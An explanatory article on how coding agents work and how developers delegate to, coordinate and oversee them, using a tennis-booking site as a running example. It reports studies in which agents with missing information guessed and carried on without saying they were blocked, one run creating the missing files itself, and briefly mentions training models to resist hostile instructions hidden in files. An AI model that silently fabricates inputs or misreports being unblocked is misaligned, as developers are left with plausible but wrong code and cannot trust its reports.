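# Coding agents: delegating, reviewing and overseeing the code they write

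## What is a coding agent, and how does its code reach users?

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in words, works on a project's code by itself and returns a finished change. It is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model alone can only return text, so engineers put it inside a program, called the harness, that lets it read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until it has finished the task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one of the most widely used agents, describes Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness that supplies its tools and manages the information it receives.

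An earlier kind of tool, the coding assistant, suggests code or answers questions while a person does the editing. The person decides whether to keep each suggestion, pastes it in and runs the program. An agent makes the edits and runs the program itself. Some assistants can read only the file the person has open, whereas Claude Code, an agent, can search a whole project, change several files together and test the result. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a Harvard study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) treat assistants and agents as two separate technologies, which firms adopted at different times. Many products now offer both, so you can't tell from a product's name which way a developer is using it.

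### The agent loop

Suppose a website takes bookings for tennis courts. A customer reserves a court in Auckland for 9 a.m. on 4 March, but the confirmation page shows 3 March. The site stores every time in UTC, the world's reference time, which is thirteen hours behind New Zealand in March. The page prints the stored date without converting it to local time. A developer starts an agent in the folder that holds the site's code and types, "Bookings in New Zealand show the wrong date. Find the cause and fix it."

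*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, rules about which files the agent may change, some facts about the computer, and the developer's request. The model then either writes a closing message to the developer or calls a tool, for example by outputting a command for the harness to run. If it calls a tool, the harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

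For the tennis site, a run might go like this:

1. Search the repository (the project's stored code, together with its history) for the code that prints booking dates.
2. Read the file that the search turned up.
3. Edit that file so that it converts the time before printing the date.
4. Write a test: a few lines of code that create an Auckland booking and check the date.
5. Run the test suite, the collection of programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. The new test fails, because the edit refers to a field called "timezone" and the site's own code spells it "time_zone".
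6. Read the error, correct the spelling and run the tests again. They all pass.
7. Write a closing message that explains the change.

The model picks each step after seeing the result of the one before, so the order isn't scripted in advance. The failed test in step 5 is useful because it gives the model a specific error message. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a run of this kind stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. Because the model itself judges whether the task is complete, someone or something else has to check that it is.

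The loop also has a limited memory. Codex sends the full history with every request, but every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. The window has to hold the instructions, the files the model has read, the output of every command and the model's own replies. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back, which may fill the window. When the text passes a set limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can be lost when this happens. If the developer of the tennis site had begun with "leave the invoices alone", compaction might remove that instruction during a long session. This is one reason why teams put lasting rules in an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session.

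A large repository will not fit in the context window, so the agent works from the parts it has looked up. If separate code prints the dates in the site's reminder emails, and the search in step 1 misses that code, the emails will still show 3 March after the agent has reported success.

### From issue to release

Before the agent started work on the tennis site, a customer complained and someone on the team wrote an issue, an entry in the project's list of faults and requests. Writing the issue is the first point where a person can steer the result. Even this small fault needs a decision about whether the page should use the court's time zone or the customer's, since the two can give different dates for a customer who books from London. The developer's request didn't specify a time zone, so the agent had to pick one.

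A person can step in again during the run. In Claude Code, pressing the Escape key stops the agent at once, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as the current tool calls finish. The developer can also ask for a plan before the agent edits anything, or set permissions so that the harness asks before it runs certain commands. Stepping in is routine on longer jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers used agents over six months. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

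The agent's work comes back as a diff, a listing of exactly which lines changed. For the tennis site it could look like this:

```diff
bookings/dates.py
  def booking_date(booking):
-     return booking.starts_at.strftime("%d %B %Y")
+     local_start = booking.starts_at.astimezone(booking.venue.time_zone)
+     return local_start.strftime("%d %B %Y")

tests/test_dates.py
+ def test_date_follows_the_venue():
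+     booking = make_booking("2026-03-03 20:00 UTC", venue="Auckland")
+     assert booking_date(booking) == "04 March 2026"
```

The change removes lines marked with a minus sign and adds lines marked with a plus sign. The line with no sign is unchanged and shows where the change belongs. The old code printed the date straight from the stored time, while the new code first converts the time to the venue's time zone. The test underneath creates a booking for 20:00 UTC on 3 March, which is 9 a.m. on 4 March in Auckland, and checks that the page gives the later date. The word "venue" shows which time zone the agent picked.

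The developer or the agent then submits the diff as a pull request, a proposed change to the repository with a short explanation. This triggers continuous integration, a service that runs the test suite and other automatic checks on the change. If a check fails, the developer or the agent fixes the code. A pass means only that the code meets the existing checks. No test on the tennis site covers the reminder emails, so the checks won't catch a mistake in them.

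The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change and accepts it, comments on it or sends it back. The reviewer of the tennis fix could object to the choice of time zone, or ask about the emails. Reviewers often have less information when an agent wrote the code. The software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a human author remembers the reasons for a change and can defend them, while an agent's reasoning usually vanishes once the diff exists. The reviewer then has to work out the purpose from the code. Osmani recommends having the agent record what it was trying to do and what it ruled out. For the tennis fix, one sentence would be enough: "I used the court's time zone because that is where the customer has to turn up." Some companies add an AI reviewer. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude reads every proposed change before it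 can enter the company's code.

If the reviewer is satisfied, a maintainer, who has authority over what goes into the project, merges the pull request into the main version of the code. Customers still see the wrong date until the next release, when the team puts the new version on its servers. Some teams release automatically after every merge, and others collect changes for days or weeks and test them together first. A person can still hold a release back, or return to the previous version if something breaks. A developer working alone on a site with few users may skip many of these steps.

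### From autocomplete to agents

The first AI coding tools to catch on guessed the rest of the line a programmer was typing, like autofill on a phone. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) credits one of them, GitHub Copilot, with bringing AI-assisted coding to wide attention in 2023. Programmers could also ask chatbots for code. From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's staff copied short snippets from chatbots into their editors, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In 2025, agents began inserting code themselves. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February of that year, and OpenAI released Codex in April, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* describes a move from code completion to systems that manage many kinds of development work.

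The tasks that agents could complete then quickly grew longer. Anthropic measures a task by how long it would take a person. By that measure, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours a year after that. Users have started delegating longer tasks too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, a quarter of the individual Codex users it sampled had delegated at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours. A model made those estimates from transcripts, and OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact.

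### Products and their use in 2026

The broadest recent survey is by JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own agent. Of the more than 15,000 professional developers it surveyed worldwide between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. The table shows the share of developers who used each product at work; one developer may use several.

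| Product | Maker | Share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub, part of Microsoft | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI | 16% |
| Cursor | Anysphere | 12% |
| JetBrains AI and Junie | JetBrains | 9% |
| OpenCode | an open-source project | 7% |
| Antigravity | Google | 6% |

These positions change fast. In January 2026, Claude Code and Cursor were both at 18%, and Codex was at 3%. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, report that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

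At the leading AI companies, models now write most of the code. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the figure was roughly 80% at his company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, and Google's engineers review that code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that had Codex write all of its code. The repository began with no human-written code. Five months later it held about a million lines, and three engineers directing Codex had merged about 1,500 pull requests.

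Elsewhere the share is lower and varies widely. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, developers estimated that agents had written about 47% of their previous month's code in full. They had written about 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% with none. The figures add up to more than 100% because people chose from ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Only about 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code. The proportion was around a third in China, Japan and South Korea, and around 16% in Europe and the UK. Programmers who mainly use C or C++ wrote 38% of their code by hand.

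The gap between 80% and 47% is only a rough measure of how far the labs are ahead, because Anthropic counts merged code, while JetBrains asked people to remember a month's work. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites another survey, by the company Sonar, in which respondents put the figure for 2025 at 42%, but that question also covered code that AI had only "significantly assisted". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* says that the answer depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts, and that nobody knows how to convert such a share into a gain in speed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. By October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying that the percentage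 was no longer relevant there, as Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido*. Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

### What a person can oversee

However much of the code an agent writes, a person can oversee its task, its actions during the run, and the code it returns. Of these, people currently have the most control over the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

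Each of the three needs its own check, as the tennis site shows. If nobody decides whose time zone the page should use, the agent can write bug-free code that shows the wrong date. If the agent ran a command that wiped the live booking records while it was looking for the cause, the diff would look the same, and a reviewer who read every line would still approve it. Even if the task is clear and the run is harmless, the code can work for Auckland but crash for a court whose record has no time zone.

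## How do developers divide work among coding agents?

Developers who use coding agents have to decide which tasks to hand over, and whether to give each task to one agent or split it among several. Whether a task suits an agent depends mostly on how long it is, how fully the developer can specify it in advance, and how easily someone can check the result.

The date fix on the tennis site does well on all of these. It takes minutes, one sentence specifies the time zone, and a test can compare the page with a known date. A request to make the booking page "less confusing" may be just as short, but nobody can write a test for it, so the team would have to watch customers use the page to see whether the change worked. Moving the site to a new payment company is easy to specify but slow to check, because a mistake may only show up when the site charges a real card twice.

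At OpenAI, how often agents succeed depends heavily on the kind of task. Without human help, agents there finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They completed 79% of checks on training runs, which monitor whether a new model is learning as expected, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

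### How long a task can an agent handle?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses the length of task a model can manage as a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

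A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A developer who could accept half the runs failing might have given it a two-hour task, while one who wanted four successes in five had to keep tasks under half an hour. Retrying a failed task helps less than these percentages suggest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

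A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The newest models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval is so wide partly because the test has few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

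In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

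The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

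Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses an extrapolation from another index of AI capability, which gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale as of 1 September. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. The true gap could be much smaller, because the 26.7 hours is a projection rather than a METR measurement and some of the tasks people give agents at work may be impossible for anyone. Still, horizons are more useful for comparing models than for deciding how large a task to delegate.

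### Why long unchecked runs fail

Small error rates compound over a long run. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each step is right 98% of the time, the steps are independent, and nobody corrects mistakes. The whole run then succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98^20). If each step is right 95% of the time, that drops to about 36%. If accuracy stays at 98% but the run has 100 steps, it drops to about 13%.

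Agents that test their work do better than this because they can fix a mistake before it ruins the run. In the tennis example, the agent misspelled a field name, saw the test fail and corrected it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, tests catch four out of five of its mistakes, and it repairs every mistake they catch. Each step then ends up correct 99% of the time, and a run of 20 steps succeeds about 82% of the time.

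That arithmetic only works if the tests cover the right behavior. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The agents could read each program's documentation and run a working copy, but they couldn't see the tests used to score them. The researchers read 17 runs by hand, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. When an agent rebuilt a database tool called skeema, its checks never connected to a database. On another task, atlas, an agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing. After the researchers added one sentence telling it to try out the original program's whole interface before writing any code, it reached 75%.

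An agent's mistakes are correlated. If it misreads the task at the start, its code and tests will share the misreading, so the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

### Ways to arrange the work

A misreading of the task takes the least work to fix before any code exists. In the simplest arrangement, one agent reads the code, writes a plan and waits for the developer to approve or correct it. The same agent then carries out the plan in the same conversation, so it keeps what it learned while reading. The developer sees only the plan, not the files it is based on. If the plan for the date fix covers the booking page but omits the reminder emails, a developer who remembers the emails will add them, but a new colleague may well approve the plan without them.

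A large feature may not fit in one run. The developer can write a specification, which states what the change must do and the limits it must respect, and split it into pieces that agents complete in separate sessions. Each agent gets its own piece and the code that earlier pieces added to the project. It doesn't get the discussions that led to the specification or the options the developer rejected, so it may reintroduce a rejected option. A rule that applies to every piece, such as "never charge a customer before the club confirms", has to appear in each piece or in an instruction file that all the agents read.

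An agent can also delegate a job by writing instructions for a second agent, called a subagent, and starting it. In Codex, which Lyu and colleagues studied, the subagent shares the main agent's files but not its conversation, and sends back a report when it finishes. If a subagent searches forty files and returns three file names, it keeps the other thirty-seven files out of the main agent's context window. But the main agent doesn't receive anything the report leaves out. If the report lists the booking page but has nothing about emails, the main agent can't tell whether the subagent checked the emails and found no dates or never checked them.

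A subagent that tests code benefits from starting without the main agent's assumptions, but it won't know the reasons for the code unless the message explains them. Lyu and colleagues tested the value of an empty conversation by stopping a single agent after many hours of work on delta, a program for viewing diffs. When they resumed its session, it spent the first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. New sessions that started from the same code tried a wider range of features and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

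When several agents edit the same folder, one can overwrite another's work or run tests on code that is changing underneath it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests letting only one session edit, giving each session its own files, or giving each session its own git worktree. Git records a project's history, and a worktree is an extra working copy of the project in its own folder. Each worktree has its own branch, a line of changes that stays separate until someone merges it. The handbook recommends worktrees as the safest default and advises running tests on each branch and again after the merge. However, on most systems, if a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command in one worktree, the permission applies in all of them.

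Agents in separate worktrees exchange no information until their branches merge, so each may be working from an outdated view of the project. *Claim Plane* (2026) points out that separate copies keep the files apart but don't make the changes compatible. Giving each agent different files doesn't guarantee a clean merge either. In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) examined 715 pairs of changes and found that 167 conflicted, including 79 pairs with no file in common. These 79 probably conflicted because the branches started from different versions of the project, so each carried other differences along with its own change. The researchers were able to isolate the actual changes in 48 of the 79 cases, and all 48 then merged cleanly.

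Starting every agent from the same version of the code avoids much of this, and an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents, can arrange it. The orchestrator in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) first gets the project running, adding placeholder functions where necessary, and saves that version as the common starting point. It then gives each of the other agents a worktree and tells them not to edit certain shared files. When it merges their branches one by one, any agent that caused a conflict has to resolve it. Because the developer hears about the work mainly through the orchestrator, they may never learn that an agent was unsure about part of its work.

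An orchestrator can also decide the order of the work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this in nine scripted scenarios. Without coordination, the agents succeeded in one. Warning them about clashing edits raised that to four, and scheduling dependent work in advance raised it to all nine. When agents worked at the same time, the warnings arrived after the edits, too late to help. The scenarios were small and built around the kind of conflict that scheduling is meant to prevent, so scheduling may not do as well on a real project.

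### A waiting list for the tennis site

Suppose the tennis site needs a waiting list. When a court is full, a customer can press a button to join the queue and see their place in it. The developer splits the feature into three tasks:

- Database: add a table that stores who is waiting for which court and time.
- Server: add the code that puts a customer into the table and works out their place.
- Interface: add the button and the message that the customer sees.

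The server code can't save anything until the table exists, so the database task has to come before the server task. The button needs a reply from the server, but the agent building it only has to know what the reply will look like. The developer can settle that in advance:

```text
request:  court, start time, customer
reply:    position   (1 = next in line)
```

The developer merges this agreement into the main version, along with a placeholder that always returns position 3. One agent can now build the button while another creates the table.

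Without the agreement, two agents may change the format of the reply in incompatible ways. Suppose the project already has a file that defines the reply, with a field called "position". The server agent renames the field "place" in one worktree, and the interface agent renames it "queue_number" in another. Both have edited the same line, so git reports a conflict and someone has to choose between the names.

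A mismatch is worse when git reports no conflict. Suppose the server agent keeps the name "position" but counts from 0, while the interface agent assumes the count starts at 1. Their edits are in different files and merge cleanly. The server's tests check for 0 and the button's tests use a made-up server reply of 1, so both pass. The first customer to join the queue then reads "You are number 0 in line". A test that runs the button and the server together after the merge would catch this.

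### A small software factory

*Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026), an engineering leader's account, describes a system that uses several of these arrangements at once. It runs around the clock, including weekends, and produces about two pull requests an hour, or around 50 releases a day. An orchestrator assigns the work. Cate checks on it between other jobs, for ten minutes at most, to answer its questions and make sure it has tasks to assign.

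Large features used to get stuck, so each one now has a specification that a person reviews, a switch to turn it on or off, and a release checklist. Cate splits the feature into pieces for the orchestrator and has a separate Claude conversation act as product owner. That conversation keeps track of the whole feature, so Cate can ask it for the status instead of working it out from a dozen GitHub issues. It runs on a more expensive model than the rest.

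Cate also often missed the orchestrator's questions when it asked them in a chat, without context. The questions now appear on a page with answer options, and the orchestrator acts on the answer the next time it checks.

People still do a lot of the work. The morning release takes between 30 minutes and two hours, and a second engineer checks database changes before they reach the test version of the site. Cate expected November's output to be roughly double that of September or October, but gives no figures for faults or cost. Cate had started too many large features at once and had not yet worked out how many to run.

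### One agent or several?

Splitting a task among agents costs money, and it brought little benefit in the best controlled comparison. Lyu and colleagues gave Codex 30 randomly drawn tasks from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo tasks involve writing a software library to match a written specification, and ProgramBench tasks involve recreating an existing program. The agent worked alone in one setup and could start subagents running the same model in the other. Each setup was scored by the average share of hidden tests that passed.

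| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The researchers priced tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, at the same rates for all three models, so the costs reflect how much text the agents processed. Subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. Some of that gain in score may be due to chance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, and a single program accounts for more than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol. With cheaper subagents,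 the score was lower than a single agent's on both benchmarks, and the cost was still higher.

Subagents didn't reliably save time. On NL2Repo, whose tests check each part of a library separately, runs with subagents averaged 19 minutes, compared with 27 for a single agent. On ProgramBench, where no test can pass until the parts fit together, the result depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 40 minutes either way, GPT-6 Sol was slower with subagents (24 minutes instead of 18), and GPT-6.1 Sol was faster with them (52 instead of 61).

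Subagents are more useful on hard tasks. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, they added 8.8 points on average with GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this gain seems to come from extra checking, because a one-sentence instruction to try out the original program added 6.7 points to a single agent. The instruction raised the cost by 50%, and subagents raised it by 275%. A few tasks pull up the average gains, though. On the median task, the instruction added only 1.3 points and subagents added 4.9. The advantage of subagents is also shrinking as models improve. They added 2.8 points with GPT-6.1 Sol, whose single agent works much longer before it stops.

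In runs of many hours, dividing the work can also improve the structure of the code. On delta, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file. A team of agents spread its code over 22 files and scored clearly higher at the same cost. But on solar, a compiler, the single agent did better.

Other comparisons also favour a single agent. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026), one agent matched and sometimes beat a group of specialised agents at writing review comments and revising code in response. *TheBotCompany* (2026) reports that its team of agents used 1.65 times as many output tokens per attempt as Claude Code. A small fix in an existing project usually involves too little work to divide. One agent is the sensible default, and subagents are worth trying when a hard task splits into separate parts or when a single agent keeps stopping too early.

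### Running many agents at once

Developers also run several agents on unrelated tasks, mainly to avoid waiting. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at a research organisation. Eight usually had three sessions going, and they typically started another while the first was busy. Unrelated tasks need far less coordination than the pieces of one feature. Running them in parallel may not save time overall, though, because someone still has to review every change.

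Running several agents at once strains the developer's attention. The people Long and colleagues interviewed missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which window belonged to which task, and struggled to resume a task after an interruption. One of them, who ran five or six agents at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

Better tools can reduce this load. The same researchers built a planning page that shows which tasks depend on each other and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In a trial, 16 developers completed short coding tasks 63% faster with these tools than without them, and reported less switching between contexts. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The developers could run agents in parallel with or without the tools, so the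 trial doesn't show whether using several agents is better than using one.

Making decisions for coding agents is just as tiring with a good dashboard. In *AI has moved the bottlenecks in software development*, jeremydmiller (2026), the owner of a software tools company, reports burning out faster during the day from switching contexts, reviewing code and making decisions quickly enough to keep the agents busy. Memory and processing power limit how many agents the owner's computer can run, but it can already run more than the owner can keep track of.

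## How do documentation and comments steer an agent that sees only part of the code?

A large codebase doesn't fit in a coding agent's context window. At roughly ten tokens a line, the million-line repository that OpenAI's team built with Codex would be about ten million tokens. Several models now have windows of around a million tokens, enough for a tenth of that code. Even less fits in practice because the code shares the window with everything else in the session. The agent therefore has to choose which files to read.

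### What a missing fact costs

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when information they need is missing. They built a task with eight parts, each of which depended on a value stored in its own file, and removed some of the values. Agents passed 32 tests with all eight values in place. The typical run passed 24 with two values missing and 16 with four missing. Each missing value broke only the part that depended on it.

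Many agents didn't report the problem. When all eight values were missing, Claude Opus said it was blocked in all eight runs, Claude Sonnet in two of eight, and GPT-5 in none. In most of the other runs the agent guessed and carried on, and in one it created all eight missing files itself. A developer may therefore get a plausible but wrong edit when a colleague would have asked a question.

An agent can also draw on what its model learned in training, but that only helps with public information. The same researchers invented four software libraries and asked models to update code from one version to the next. None of the 154 attempts made from memory alone met a single requirement. When the prompt included the rules and source files, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine of the twelve requirements. Training data probably covers how a popular payment library works, but an agent can't apply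 the tennis club's rule that bookings are refunded in full when it rains unless someone writes it down.

Once a fact was in the context window, its position made no measurable difference, even when it was 128,000 characters away from the edit. In another test, an agent read sixteen rules once and then worked through up to 96 unrelated tasks. It followed every rule in all seven runs, even after about 140,000 tokens. However, that is only about a seventh of a million-token window, and the rules were easy to follow. Irrelevant code did seem to hurt when it was inside the files the agent had to edit. Claude completed one of six such tasks, compared with two of three in a lean version of the project, but there were too few runs to be confident about this.

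### What survives the end of a session

Each Claude Code session starts with an empty context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. If a developer explains the refund policy to an agent on Monday, an agent started on Tuesday won't know the policy unless it is written in a file.

Even the agent's own code may not be enough to remind it of what it has already written. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs over a series of steps. The benchmark wipes the conversation after each step, so the agent has only the code and the new specification to go on (*Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper*, 2026). Snorkel AI describes one problem in which agents write a calculation in the first step and are explicitly told to use it in the fifth, but often rewrite it from scratch and get it wrong.

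Compaction, which shortens the history of a long session, can also lose information. According to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), Claude Code then reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved notes from disk. It reloads instruction files in subfolders when it next reads a file they apply to. A rule that the developer only typed into the chat isn't saved on disk, so it can't be reloaded this way.

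### How written guidance reaches the agent

Instruction files are the most dependable way to guide an agent because the harness loads them whether or not the agent looks for them. The two most widely documented sets of loading rules differ in ways a team may not expect. The table combines Anthropic's guide with OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
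| File name | CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md |
| Loaded at the start | Personal file, then files from the starting folder and every folder above it | Personal file, then at most one file per folder, from the project's top folder down to the starting folder |
| Files in folders below the starting one | Loaded when Claude reads a file there | Not loaded automatically |
| Order | Most general first, most specific last | Most general first, most specific last |
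| Length | Anthropic advises under 200 lines per file | By default, Codex stops adding files at 32 KiB in total |

Suppose the tennis site has a payments folder whose instruction file forbids test charges on the live card system. If a developer starts Codex in the project's top folder, Codex won't load that rule, even if it later works on the payments code. Claude Code would load its version of the file, CLAUDE.md, when it opened a file in the payments folder. A team that uses both tools can write its rules in AGENTS.md and have CLAUDE.md import them. GitHub's Copilot agent reads files with either name, according to *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (GitHub, 2025).

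Both Claude Code and Codex join the instruction files into one text, so contradictory rules can end up side by side. According to OpenAI's guide, the more specific file takes priority because it comes later. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose between conflicting rules arbitrarily. Anthropic also describes the files as context rather than enforcement, so a team that must prevent an action has to block it in the harness.

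Guidance that matters only occasionally can load when it is needed. Claude Code supports rules that apply only to certain files, and both tools support skills, stored instructions for a particular kind of job, such as preparing a release. In Claude Code, a skill's short description is always in the context window, and the full text loads when the agent uses the skill, according to Mintlify's *context loading*.

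Agents can open ordinary documents too, but they often don't. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found no recorded use of documentation in 43% of them. Where agents did read or write documents, 60.5% of the activity involved instruction files or the agents' own working notes, and 1.3% involved references that describe a library's functions. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026), agents that weren't directed to a project's policy file opened it in only 3.5% of 347 runs. A team that wants an agent to read a document should name it in the task or the instruction file.

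More documentation doesn't always help. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) gave agents summaries of the code in ten repositories, and the agents resolved no more issues than they did with only the issue text and source code. The summaries described code that the agents could already read, whereas the text added in Mohammadi's experiments contained facts that the agents had no other way to find.

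The code's names, types and tests also guide the agent. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict what short programs would output. Accuracy on one set of programs fell by 8 percentage points when they replaced meaningful names with labels such as "Var_1". A type declares what kind of value the code accepts, for example a whole number of cents. Unlike a name or a comment, a type or a test can produce an error message when the code stops matching it.

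Agents also write notes for later sessions. Claude Code's automatic memory records corrections and preferences, and each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of it. These notes save the developer from repeating a correction, but a mistaken note also loads in every session until someone removes it.

### One function with four comments

An agent sees a comment when it opens the file, usually just before it changes the code underneath. This makes comments a good place for facts that matter only to that piece of code.

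When a customer picks a court on the tennis site, they have ten minutes to pay. The payment company can take another minute to confirm the payment, so the site waits eleven minutes before offering the court to anyone else. A developer who doesn't know this tells an agent, "Unpaid courts stay blocked for longer than the ten minutes we give customers. Fix it." The agent finds this function:

```python
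def hold_expired(booking, now):
    return now - booking.held_at > timedelta(minutes=11)
```

Without a comment, the 11 looks like a mistake, and the agent will probably change it to 10. Unless a test covers late payments, the test suite will still pass, and two customers will be able to pay for the same court.

```python
# Return True if the hold is more than 11 minutes old.
def hold_expired(booking, now):
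    return now - booking.held_at > timedelta(minutes=11)
```

This comment repeats the code, so the agent will probably make the same change. But it now has to update two numbers, and if it misses the one in the comment, the next reader won't know which is right.

```python
# Customers get 10 minutes, but the payment company can confirm
# 1 minute late. Releasing the court sooner could sell it twice.
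def hold_expired(booking, now):
    return now - booking.held_at > timedelta(minutes=11)
```

The agent now has a reason to leave the 11 alone and explain the problem to the developer. It may still change the number, because the developer asked for a fix and a comment carries less weight than a request. Xu and Wu explain in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) that AI companies train models to rank text returned by tools, including source files, below instructions, in order to protect agents from hostile instructions hidden in files.

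```python
# Customers get 10 minutes. The payment company confirms at once,
# so the court needs no extra time.
def hold_expired(booking, now):
    return now - booking.held_at > timedelta(minutes=11)
```

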